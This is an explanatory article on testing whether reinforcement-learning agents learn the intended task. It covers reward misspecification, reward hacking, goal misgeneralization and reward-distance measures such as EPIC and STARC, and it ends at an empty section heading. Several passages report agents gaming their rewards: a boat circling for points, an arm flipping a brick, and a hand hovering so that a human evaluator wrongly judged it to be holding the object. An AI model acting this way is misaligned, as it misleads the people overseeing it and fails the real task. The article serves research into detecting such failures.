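# How to tell whether a reinforcement-learning agent has learned what people asked of it

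## What it means for an agent to have learned what was asked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. A person has an outcome in mind, called the intent, and expresses it in a form the training process can use, called the specification. The specification may be a scoring rule, a goal, a logical formula, a set of demonstrations or preferences, or an instruction in ordinary language. Training uses only the specification, so a high score shows that the agent satisfies the specification as scored, but not that it does what the person intended.

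### A robot on a grid

Alice, an imaginary engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass, and she expects it to meet only lawns and dirt paths. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned her problem into a small simulated world called Lavaland, a grid whose cells are dirt, grass, target or, on some maps, lava. The state is whatever about the present situation bears on what happens next: the robot's position and the terrain. The actions are moves in the four compass directions. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state, and a rollout is one recorded attempt with that policy. The reward function gives each step a number. In one version of Lavaland the numbers are +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Their sum over an attempt is the return, and training searches for the policy with the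 highest expected return. (Many systems also discount later rewards, so that they count for less.)

Small choices in the set-up, such as the rule for ending an attempt, can change which policy is best even when Alice's wish and her three numbers stay the same. Suppose the target is four moves away along dirt and the robot has ten moves. If the attempt ends at the target, the direct route crosses three dirt cells and earns 1.3. Wandering on dirt for nine moves and stepping onto the target with the tenth earns 1.9, so the best policy delays reaching the target, which is the opposite of what Alice wanted. If the robot can instead stay on the target and collect +1 for every remaining move, the direct route earns 7.3 and is the best policy.

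### From intent to behaviour

*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes what the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system does. A tester also needs to distinguish the written objective from the signal that reaches the agent, and behaviour in training from behaviour elsewhere. The full chain runs from intent to specification, to training signal, to policy, to behaviour in new situations, and it can fail at any step.

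The first link fails when Alice leaves something out of the reward or gets a trade-off wrong. The robot then collects all the available reward but still doesn't do what she wanted, as with the dawdling. The error can also go unnoticed. If she forgot about lava, the robot's behavior looks fine until a map contains some.

At the second level, implementation, the rule is sound but is computed incorrectly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that learned to grasp from a human evaluator's judgements. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to hold it. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the paper treats capturing the concept of the task as part of designing a specification, and treats mistaken assumptions about the environment and reward tampering as problems of implementation. An implementation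 fault shows up as a difference between the logged reward and the reward the rule would give if someone applied it by hand to the true state of the world.

The third link is learning. A robot with too little practice performs badly and earns a low return, so the failure is easy to see. But training can also end with a high return and the wrong rule. Suppose the target was at the end of a dirt path on every training map. "Go to the target" and "follow the dirt to its end" would then earn identical returns, and we couldn't distinguish them using any number from training. The difference would appear only at the last link, on a map where the target is away from the path. There, the first policy would reach the target, while the second would follow the path to the wrong cell.

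### The Lego brick and the boat race

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or seven and a half seconds. The reward that matched this goal was 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. With that reward alone, the arm did not learn the task when both bricks started on the table, because random movement almost never produces a stack. The team therefore added intermediate rewards, known as shaping, of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming it could be there only if the arm was holding it.

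While Popov and colleagues were designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over. They blamed a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". Krakovna and colleagues later gave the better-known version, in which the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm could raise that face by turning the block upside down. The first account describes an error in computing the reward, while the second describes a poor specification, because it used the height of a face to stand for stacking. A film of the flip is consistent with both, so deciding between them requires the reward code and some knowledge of what its writer meant.

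Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. It is easy to miss one of these conditions.

A less famous failure from the same project had a different cause. The arm sometimes held the brick and would not stack it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. Under the published values, a finished stack gives four times as much reward per step as a grasp, so with enough time left, the intended behaviour would have produced a higher total reward. Comparing the two returns would show that this was a failure to learn, though an onlooker could easily mistake it for exploitation of the reward. Shaping the reward was one remedy, but Popov and colleagues also found another. When they started attempts at points along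 the path of an already successful controller, the plain reward for stacking was enough, and the arm learned the task within a million steps.

The boat race comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners. Most human players take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Completing the course in the normal way could not have earned as high a score.

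Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. Shaping can avoid this if it rewards only changes in some measure of progress, so that a boat gains nothing by returning to where it began. They define specification gaming, also called reward hacking, as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Whether a behaviour fits this definition depends on what people wanted, which can't be determined from the score. AlphaGo's Move 37, in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, was also a solution nobody expected, but people admired it. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped brick on one spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

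### Telling the failures apart

Misspecification is a property of the specification, and it means that the specification's best solution is not the behaviour the person wanted. Gaming, misgeneralization and incompetence describe what an agent does.

| Failure | What an observer sees | Observation that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | Possibly nothing, if the agent is too weak to exploit the flaw | Some behaviour, even one scripted by hand, earns more specified reward than the intended behaviour |
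| Specification gaming | A high score and the wrong outcome | The specified reward is high in the very rollouts that miss the intent |
| Goal misgeneralization | Skilled behaviour towards the wrong end, in situations unlike training | The specified reward is low there, and a little more training brings out the intended behaviour |
| Incompetence | Low reward, with aimless or broken behaviour | No plausible alternative task on which the agent does well |

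The first row shows why a specification can seem adequate for years. Krakovna and colleagues note that a weak learning algorithm may miss the intricate solution that a strong one finds, and so stay closer to the intent. Some writers define misspecification more broadly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a reward as misspecified whenever it ranks behaviours in a different order from the true objective, even if the difference is only among behaviours other than the best.

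 The wider definition suits practice, since trained agents rarely reach the optimum and the ranking of mediocre behaviours decides where they end up.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest demonstration of the difference between the last two rows. It describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from one attempt to the next. During training an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the team flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot past every obstacle while its reward, which it could observe, fell further below zero. The upside-down agent had lost its competence, while the agent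 following the anti-expert was still competent but used its skill for the wrong task, with worse results, since an agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1. The reward function was correct throughout. "Goal" here means a task that the behaviour solves well, and Shah and colleagues do not assume that the agent represents or desires anything.

Shah and colleagues add a condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that brief further training or a better prompt would bring out the ability. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe an agent in the video game CoinRun that ran to the end of the level, past a coin that had moved. Their definition requires only that the reward is low and that pursuit of some reward explains the behaviour better than an unoptimised policy does.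 If Alice's robot followed the dirt to its end because its camera could not distinguish the target from dirt, Langosco and colleagues could count this as goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, and the remedy would be a new camera.

Failures cannot be classified by when they appear. A robot that drives into unforeseen lava fails only after training, but the fault lies in the specification, because the reward function has no penalty for lava and still gives the robot a high score. Classification also depends on what counts as part of the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, and under that definition a set of maps whose targets always stand at the end of a path is a specification error.

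### Too little and too much

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) defines exactly what makes a specification correct or faulty in deterministic environments. The target trace is the sequence of states and actions that the person wants. A specification is correct if some optimal solution produces that trace, and misspecified if none does. It is underspecified if other optimal solutions produce different traces. It is overspecified if it singles out the target trace but a smaller specification would too. The size of a reward function is the number of its non-zero entries.

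Suppose two dirt routes of equal length lead to the target, and Alice wants the agent to take the left one because the right one passes a neighbour's door. Rewarding only arrival at the target underspecifies the task, because both routes are then optimal. Adding one penalty beside the door makes only the left route optimal. Penalizing every cell off the left route does the same, but it is more than the task needs and will discourage a sensible detour when the left route is blocked.

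Under these definitions, a reward of zero everywhere is correct for any feasible trace, because it makes all behaviour optimal. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) sets a stricter standard, under which a reward function is misspecified if any optimal policy violates any of the person's expectations. This standard is more useful to a tester, because an agent trained on an underspecified reward may take the left-hand route by luck, and a second agent trained on the same reward from a different random start may take the right-hand route.

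### A written reward as evidence of intent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot treat Alice's reward function as an observation about her intent, made with particular maps in mind. A robot that treats it as the definition of her intent will drive through lava. They assume that a designer tends to write reward functions that produce good behaviour, by her true standards, in the world she was thinking of. They model the probability that she writes a given set of weights as proportional to exp(βV), where V is the expected true return of the behaviour those weights produce in the training world and β expresses how reliable a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each set of weights she might have meant, given the weights she wrote.

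No training map contains lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the robot's behaviour on those maps nor V. Alice's silence on lava is therefore no evidence that she considers it harmless, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. A cautious planner uses that uncertainty by drawing sample weights from the distribution and choosing a route that does well even when it scores each cell by the least favourable sample.

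Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on maps with 5 percent lava and counted the runs that touched it. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The advantage persisted when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements per cell. When the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for target, every method did much worse. No human designer took part, and the experimenters drew the reward functions at random or fixed them in advance. The results therefore support the inference under an assumed pattern of human error, but the experiments did not test whether people err in that pattern. The planner's caution also has a drawback, since it would avoid an unforeseen pot of gold as readily as lava.

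Inverse reward design also assumes that there is a true reward function to recover. *Expectation Alignment* describes a case where there may not be one. A person thinks certain switches work the opposite way from how they actually do, so the rewards she would write do not lead the robot to the state she wants, and any reward that would lead it there looks wrong to her. We can still check whether the outcome meets her expectations, and the robot should recognise when it cannot meet them.

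Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would eventually use their uncertainty to question the designer, and recent work does this. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot carrying a mug shows how it would move under its current reward, then asks for a demonstration that focuses on the underspecified feature, such as the distance to a laptop. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses comparisons instead of demonstrations, and its method recovered the true reward faster than standard preference learning, in simulation and with human participants. But the method takes the list of underspecified features as given, so if the list is wrong, the questions can be about the wrong features.

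### The evaluation is a specification too

To detect any of these failures, someone has to measure the intended outcome separately from the reward. This measure, called a true task metric, can also fail to capture the intent, just as a reward function can. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score reflected finishing the race. The circling boat outscored a human player on that benchmark. Popov and colleagues plotted return in their learning curves, so a flipped brick that earned the grasping reward would have raised the curve.

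When a person judges an agent in place of a score, the agent can still learn to look successful without doing what was asked. The hovering hand deceived someone who was looking at it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people evaluating them, but no more accurate.

A second measure helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. For the Lego task, a test for contact between the two bricks would reject a brick flipped over on the table. But it would accept a brick leaning against the side of the other, unless someone added a check for alignment.

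## What can be proved about a reward function or an agent

A proof can cover situations that nobody has tested, if its assumptions hold. Most proofs about reward functions concern regret, which is the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the agent's policy. Both returns use the true reward, a reward function that expresses exactly what the person wants. If Alice could prove that training on her written reward always leads to low regret, she would not have to discover its flaws by watching the robot.

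Subtracting one set of numbers from the other does not work as a way to compare the written reward with the true one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *STARC*. Multiplying every reward by a hundred changes the numbers a lot but leaves every preference between policies the same. A reward function with tiny values differs very little from its negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders.

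### Three rewards for one corridor

Suppose Alice's robot works in a corridor with three positions: start, middle and target. From the start it can stay or move to the middle. From the middle it can move to the target or back to the start. Once at the target, it stays there whatever action it takes. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, a factor usually written γ.

| Move | Task reward | Shaped copy | Flawed reward |
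|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Middle to target | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle to start | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Stay at target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Return for going straight to the target* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| *Return for shuttling between start and middle forever* | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |

Under the shaped copy, a robot gains nothing by reaching the middle and turning back, even though the copy rewards reaching the middle and not the target. The robot gains 0.9 at the middle and loses 1 when it turns back one step later, and after discounting the two cancel exactly. The flawed reward keeps the bonus but omits the penalty for turning back, so a robot that shuttles collects 0.9 on every second move, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or 4.74. The best policy under the flawed reward therefore never reaches the target. Its true return is 0 and its regret is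 0.9, the full return available. The boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners exploited the same kind of repeated reward.

The shaped copy is an example of potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move. Here the middle has potential 1 and the other positions have 0. Along any path, the potential added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, which leaves only the starting state's potential and a final term that discounting shrinks toward zero. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such additions never change which policies are best. They also proved the converse, that any other kind of addition will change the best policies for some reward and some environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave,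 Dennis and colleagues, 2020) restates this result. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policies unchanged.

When attempts have a fixed length, the final term no longer vanishes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the extra condition that the potential must be zero in every state where an attempt ends. Suppose Alice gives the middle a potential of 2 and stops each attempt after three moves. Going straight to the target still earns 0.9. A robot that waits at the start and steps onto the middle with its last move earns 1.46, because the attempt ends before the robot leaves the middle, which would cancel the bonus.

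The theorem also covers only the best policies, which an agent may never find. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) cites maze experiments in which a reward based on the distance to the goal led agents into local optima, and others in which shortest-path distance worked better than simple distance.

The harm a flaw does depends on its size and on how much the agent values the future. With a bonus of 0.2 instead of 0.9, going straight earns 1.1 and shuttling earns 1.05, so the best policy still reaches the target. Shuttling earns more once the bonus passes about 0.21. Raising γ to 0.99 lowers that threshold to about 0.02. Making the agent more far-sighted can therefore turn a harmless error into a serious one, even if the reward function stays the same.

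### Comparing two rewards without training

The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and examine the policy's rollouts. Gleave and colleagues object that training may fail even when the reward is right, and that a wrong reward may happen to produce the right behaviour. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so nobody notices the mistake until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

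Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, compares the rewards directly. Its first step removes any shaping by replacing the reward for each move with a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The formula starts with the reward for the move, adds γ times the average reward for leaving the next state, and subtracts both the average reward for leaving the current state and γ times the average reward when S, A and S′ are all drawn at random.

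The move from start to middle shows why this works. In this example, each average treats all three positions as equally likely destinations, and the task reward is zero for moves the robot can't make. The move itself has a task reward of 0. The average task reward is 1/3 for leaving the middle, 0 for leaving the start, and 1/9 overall, so the standard form is 0 + 0.3 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.2. For the shaped copy, with the shaping formula applied to all nine pairs of positions, the standard form is also 0.9 − 0.33 − 0.3 − 0.07 = 0.2.

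The second step is to sample moves from a distribution, called the coverage distribution, and compute the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over that sample. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, because correlation doesn't. In the corridor, the distance between the task reward and its shaped copy is 0. The distance between the task reward and the flawed reward is 0.31 if the six combinations of position and action are weighted equally.

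Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret from optimising reward B when A is the true reward is at most

16 K ‖A‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖A‖ measures the size of the numbers in A, and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the moves that the two best policies make. As D approaches zero, so does the regret. At larger distances the bound can be too loose to help. For the flawed corridor reward it comes out above 100, although no policy in the corridor can lose more than 0.9.

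EPIC does not use the dynamics, the rules by which actions lead to new states, so the guarantee extends to environments the agent has not met, as long as K is finite there. In one grid example, two rewards have the same best policy when every move succeeds. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, because on a slippery floor the agent would detour around a cliff under one of them. But a large distance does not imply large regret. If every action sent the agent to a random state, all policies would do equally well, and no reward could cause any regret.

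In a simulated maze, EPIC distance predicted how well training would go. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data and used random moves to measure their distances from the true reward. The rewards learned from numerical labels and from preferences had distances of 0.036 and 0.069, and policies trained on them scored −5.47 and −5.57, compared with −5.19 for training on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.572 and 0.776, and policies trained on them scored −27.3 and −30.7. The gap between the good and bad rewards persisted in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

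### Rewards for impossible moves

EPIC's averages include moves that cannot happen, such as a jump from the target back to the middle. A hand-written formula gives a sensible number for such a jump, but a neural network that learned the reward from real movements can output anything, because its training data contained no such jumps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

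Their measure, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps EPIC's two steps but draws next states from a model of how the environment behaves. For a move from s to s′, it averages over the states the agent could reach from s and those it could reach from s′. The final term still pairs a state reachable from s with one reachable from s′. In the corridor, independent draws can pair the start with the target, although the robot cannot get from one to the other in a single move. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such pairs are at least close to real movements.

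Both measures were tested in a game where an agent steers around bouncing balls. One network had learned a shaped version of the true reward from numerical labels, and a policy trained on it did as well as one trained on the shaped reward itself. EPIC put this network at a distance of 0.690 from the true reward, while DARD put it at 0.028. In a robot-arm task, EPIC also ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. It placed the one learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from labels (0.165 against 0.182), but the resulting policies scored 32.8 and 82.3, respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for labels, but the gap was small given that one policy scored less than half as much as the other.

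Unlike EPIC, DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues proved no bound on regret for it. They also found it unsuitable when neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, because the comparison then mostly picks up noise. This happens, for example, when a robot takes very short steps and its reward is the negative of its distance from a goal.

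### What STARC guarantees

Skalse and colleagues, including EPIC's lead author Adam Gleave, set out to find a distance between reward functions that is small exactly when regret must be small. They proposed a family of measures called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), each of which is computed in three steps.

The first step again puts each reward into a standard form, but it also removes one more difference that doesn't affect behaviour. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 2 for one state and 0 for the other is the same, on average, as a reward of 1 for both. EPIC treats these rewards as different because their averages would differ if the probabilities changed, while STARC treats them as equal in the given environment. One way to do this is to choose any fixed reference policy, let V(s) be its expected return from state s, and replace the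 reward for each action with the expected value of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′).

If the reference policy always moves forward, this number is how much the robot gains or loses by taking one different action and then moving forward again. Under the task reward, waiting at the start loses 0.09 and turning back from the middle loses 0.19. The losses are identical under the shaped copy. Under the flawed reward, waiting loses 0.18 but turning back gains 0.62, so the fault shows up as a change of sign.

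The second step divides each standardised reward by its overall size, which removes differences of scale. The third measures the distance between the results. With straight-line distance, the maximum is 2. The shaped copy is at distance 0 from the task reward, and the flawed reward is at 1.87. With a reference policy that moves at random, the flawed reward's distance is nearly the same, at 1.85. Halving the 1.87 to match EPIC's scale gives 0.94 for the flawed reward, whereas its EPIC distance is 0.31.

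Write J₁ for a policy's expected return under the true reward, and d for the STARC distance to some other reward. Suppose the other reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as policy π₁. Skalse and colleagues proved that there is a constant U, for the environment in question, such that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

The left side is what the person loses if the agent switches from π₁ to π₂. The bracket on the right is the range between the best and worst policies, so the bound limits the loss as a share of that range. They call a distance with this property sound. They also proved completeness, which means that for some pair of policies the loss is at least another constant times the range times d. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.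 Any other measure with both properties can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

The bound covers any two policies, whereas the theorem that Gleave and colleagues published covers only the best ones. This difference matters for the mild flaw, which has a bonus of 0.2. The best policy under the flawed reward has no regret, yet that reward's STARC distance from the task reward is about 0.99. A half-trained robot might toss a coin at the start to decide whether to wait or move, and always continue from the middle to the target. It would earn 0.82 under the task reward and 1.0 under the flawed one. Shuttling earns 0 under the task reward and 1.05 under the flawed one, so an optimiser that replaced the coin-tossing policy with shuttling would increase the flawed reward, but the robot would stop reaching the target. Training usually ends short of the optimum, so the broader guarantee is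 closer to what a tester needs.

Measured this way, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret. The upper bound it does have grows with the size of the reward values, which can be enormous even when all policies have similar returns. Suppose two reward functions both give 1,000 for a jump the robot can't make and disagree about the moves it can make. If the sample covers every pair of states, the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation and the distance is close to zero, even if the two functions rank the possible policies in opposite orders. EPIC has no lower bound because, as Skalse and colleagues proved, some pairs of reward functions rank policies identically in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance. DARD also lacks a lower bound in some environments, because rewards for impossible moves can still affect it. Their paper leaves open whether DARD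 has an upper bound.

This disagreement is partly about what the measure is for. Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that stays informative when the environment changes, so it has to take some account of moves that are impossible in the current environment. A STARC distance describes one environment, and a tester has to recompute it for each new one.

Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC measure built in the same way. With a poor choice of formula for size and distance, EPIC's correlation fell to 0.052.

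Their robot-arm experiment shows how imprecise sampling-based estimates can be in a continuous environment. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should be 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance between the true reward and its negative was 1.71. The method still ranked the candidates as expected, so it could help someone choose among several rewards, but they could learn very little from a single estimate of 0.90.

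Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object to the amount of computation STARC can require. Its standard form uses the expected return V of the reference policy, and estimating V in a large environment requires training a neural network. They call this "somewhat contradictory", because direct comparison was supposed to avoid that kind of iterative computation. The objection has some merit, although evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one.

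Their own concern is sparse data. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They standardised the same transition 1,000 times under different random shapings, which should give the same answer every time. The standard deviation of EPIC's results was 0 with all transitions sampled, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36 with about 77 percent missing. Their alternative adds averages that rely on the transitions present in the data. It was more stable than EPIC but takes more computation.

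### A small error can cause a large loss

People often check a reward network's average error on held-out data. A low average does not guarantee low regret, because the average depends on how often each situation occurs in the data, and a trained policy can make rare situations common. If the network's only error is to overrate one transition by 1, and that transition makes up one in ten thousand of the test data, the average error is 0.0001. But a policy that can repeat the transition at every step collects 10 units of false reward, with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

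Gleave and colleagues deliberately built such a case. Their "Mirage" reward matches the true reward everywhere in the maze except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement seldom reaches that spot, and an expert almost never does. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on random movement, smaller than for any of the four learned rewards, and 0.00005 when measured on the expert's movement. Yet the policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while the policy trained on the true reward scored −5.19. The problem showed up only when the distance was measured on a mixture of random and expert movement, which got around the wall and then wandered. That distance was 0.397.

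In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the experimenters added a bonus to just three transitions. In three randomly generated environments, the best policies under the altered rewards ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. The experimenters chose the transitions and the size of the bonus to produce that result, just as Gleave and colleagues chose where to put the mirage. Both cases prove that small, local errors can be disastrous, but neither measures how often ordinary reward learning produces them.

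### Asking the agent

A correct reward function does not guarantee a correct agent. The agent that followed the "anti-expert" in Shah and colleagues' experiment had trained on a correct reward function, so all three distances would have been zero. A tester has to examine the agent itself to find that kind of failure.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, asked how short such an examination could be. They compare it to a driving test, in which a few questions should separate acceptable agents from unacceptable ones. A policy is ε-aligned if, from every state, its expected return under the person's reward is within ε of the best possible:

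V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for all states s

Exact alignment means ε is zero. In the corridor, the coin-tossing robot loses 0.08 from the start and nothing from the middle, so it is 0.1-aligned. The shuttling robot loses 0.9 from the start and 1 from the middle. Because the definition covers every state, a policy fails even if it would behave badly only in a state it rarely visits. The designer of the test also sets limits on the probability of passing a misaligned robot and of failing an aligned one, then looks for the smallest set of questions that meets both limits.

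The short tests depend on the robot being rational, meaning that it always picks an action that maximises its expected return under its own reward function. They also depend on that reward being a weighted sum of features the tester knows, such as the colour of a cell. If both conditions hold, the tester can work out in advance a list of inequalities that the robot's weights must satisfy.

The corridor needs only two checks. Let m be the robot's weight for arriving at the middle and g its weight for arriving at the target. Going straight from the start must be worth more than waiting one move first, which requires 0.1m + 0.09g > 0. Going on from the middle must be worth more than turning back once and then finishing, which requires g > 0.9m + 0.81g, or m < 0.21g. Any rational robot whose weights pass both checks will go straight to the target, however else its reward differs from Alice's.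 The flawed reward has m = 0.9 and g = 1 and fails the second check. The mild version, with m = 0.2, passes both even though STARC places it far from the task reward, because this test covers only a robot that has found its best policy.

How many questions the tester needs depends on what the robot can answer:

| Question to the robot | Number needed to check exact alignment |
|---|---|
| What are your reward weights? | One |
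| What reward do you assign to this state? | At most one per feature |
| What return do you expect from here? | At most k(d + 1), for k features and d possible next states |
| Which of these two trajectories do you prefer? | Few; a logarithmic number of random comparisons describes the inequalities accurately |
| What would you do in this state? | No number is enough |

In an island grid with a reward of 50 for the goal, −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for water, two preference questions were enough to verify any rational robot. One tests whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and the other tests whether it prefers crossing land to crossing water.

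So few questions are enough because the tester assumes the robot is rational. If she knows the robot's weights and that it maximises the corresponding return, she can deduce what it will do in states she never asked about. Without that assumption, each answer is evidence about only one state, and it may not settle even that, since a policy that chooses at random could give the right answer now and act differently next time. In this case, Brown and colleagues use heuristics to choose which states to ask about. One picks states where the best action is much better than the average action, and it produced many redundant questions. Another, which follows a few highly informative trajectories, was nearly perfect in their grids. A third, which derives its states from the list of inequalities, needed fewer questions but let more misaligned robots pass.

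Trained neural networks rarely satisfy the rationality assumption exactly. An agent that learned to follow a path's edge to the target may have no stable ranking of trajectories to report. If one part of a robot's system produces its stated preferences and another produces its actions, the robot could answer every preference question correctly and still drive onto the grass. A version of the test for approximate alignment leaves out comparisons between nearly equal options. This allows for slightly imperfect robots, but not for robots whose actions are separate from their answers.

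Brown and colleagues also proved that testing a robot in two environments is enough to establish ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and true reward, even if the actions and dynamics differ. This requires a tester who can build any environments she likes and observe the robot's entire best policy in each. Learning the robot's full reward, by contrast, would take more queries as the number of states grew. Few real testers could construct the two environments, and the theorem again assumes a rational robot.

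### When no single reward will do

Every result so far assumes that a true reward exists. *Expectation Alignment* proves that sometimes no reward function can serve as the true reward. It describes what a person wants as a set of expectations. Each expectation compares how often the robot visits certain states with a number between 0 and 1, using a relation such as "equal to" or "greater than". For example, "never enter lava" means that the robot's visiting frequency for the lava cells is equal to zero.

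The person checks her reward against her own beliefs about how the robot and the world work. A reward is "human-sufficient" if every policy she thinks the robot might choose would meet all her expectations in her model. The theorem is that her model and the robot's real situation can differ in such a way that every human-sufficient reward is misspecified for the robot.

The proof is the two-switch example from the previous section. One switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person mistakes each switch for the other.

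The example depends on the paper's choice to define reward over a state and an action. The robot can take no action once it reaches an end state, so the person can only assign a reward to pressing a switch. A reward for arriving in the safe state, which the formulas for EPIC and STARC allow, would satisfy her in both models. The theorem still holds for rewards defined this paper's way. For designers, rewarding outcomes is less vulnerable to mistaken beliefs about the dynamics than rewarding actions, but it works only if the robot can detect the outcome.

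### Where the true reward comes from

Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a tester can rarely compare a learned reward with the true one outside benchmarks. If she had the true reward in a usable form, she could train on it. The researchers suggest measuring the distances among rewards learned by different methods and giving more credence to those in a large cluster. But methods that learn from the same people can share the same mistakes. If the evaluators of the simulated hand all mistakenly believed it was holding the object, the rewards learned from their judgements would be similar but wrong.

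Gleave and colleagues also suggest inspecting one reward in a cluster with interpretability methods, which try to work out what a network has learned by examining its internals. If the inspection correctly finds that this reward is close to the true reward, any reward close to it cannot be far from the true reward either, because EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality. Wulfe and colleagues warn that designers may rely on reward distances where they do not apply, or use them in place of other checks, and so deploy an unsafe system. Designers could make that mistake if they trusted a reward because it was close to one that only appeared sound on inspection.

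Other methods replace the true reward with a person's answers. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, for instance, compares a reward function's ranking of trajectories with a person's. Brown and colleagues also built tests from preferences alone, in a driving simulator. The best tests classified robots with 100 percent accuracy when a program with a known reward supplied the preferences, and one of these tests needed only six questions. In a pilot study that used people's preferences instead, the resulting test was right 72 percent of the time.

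## Whether people can write and check specifications

A proof about a reward function starts from a reward that somebody has already written. To study how well people write and check specifications, researchers give them a task and compare their answers with one they know to be right. There are few such studies, and most are small. Their tasks are also simpler than most tasks that call for reinforcement learning, because the researchers need to know exactly which answers are correct.

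### Goals and rewards from beginners

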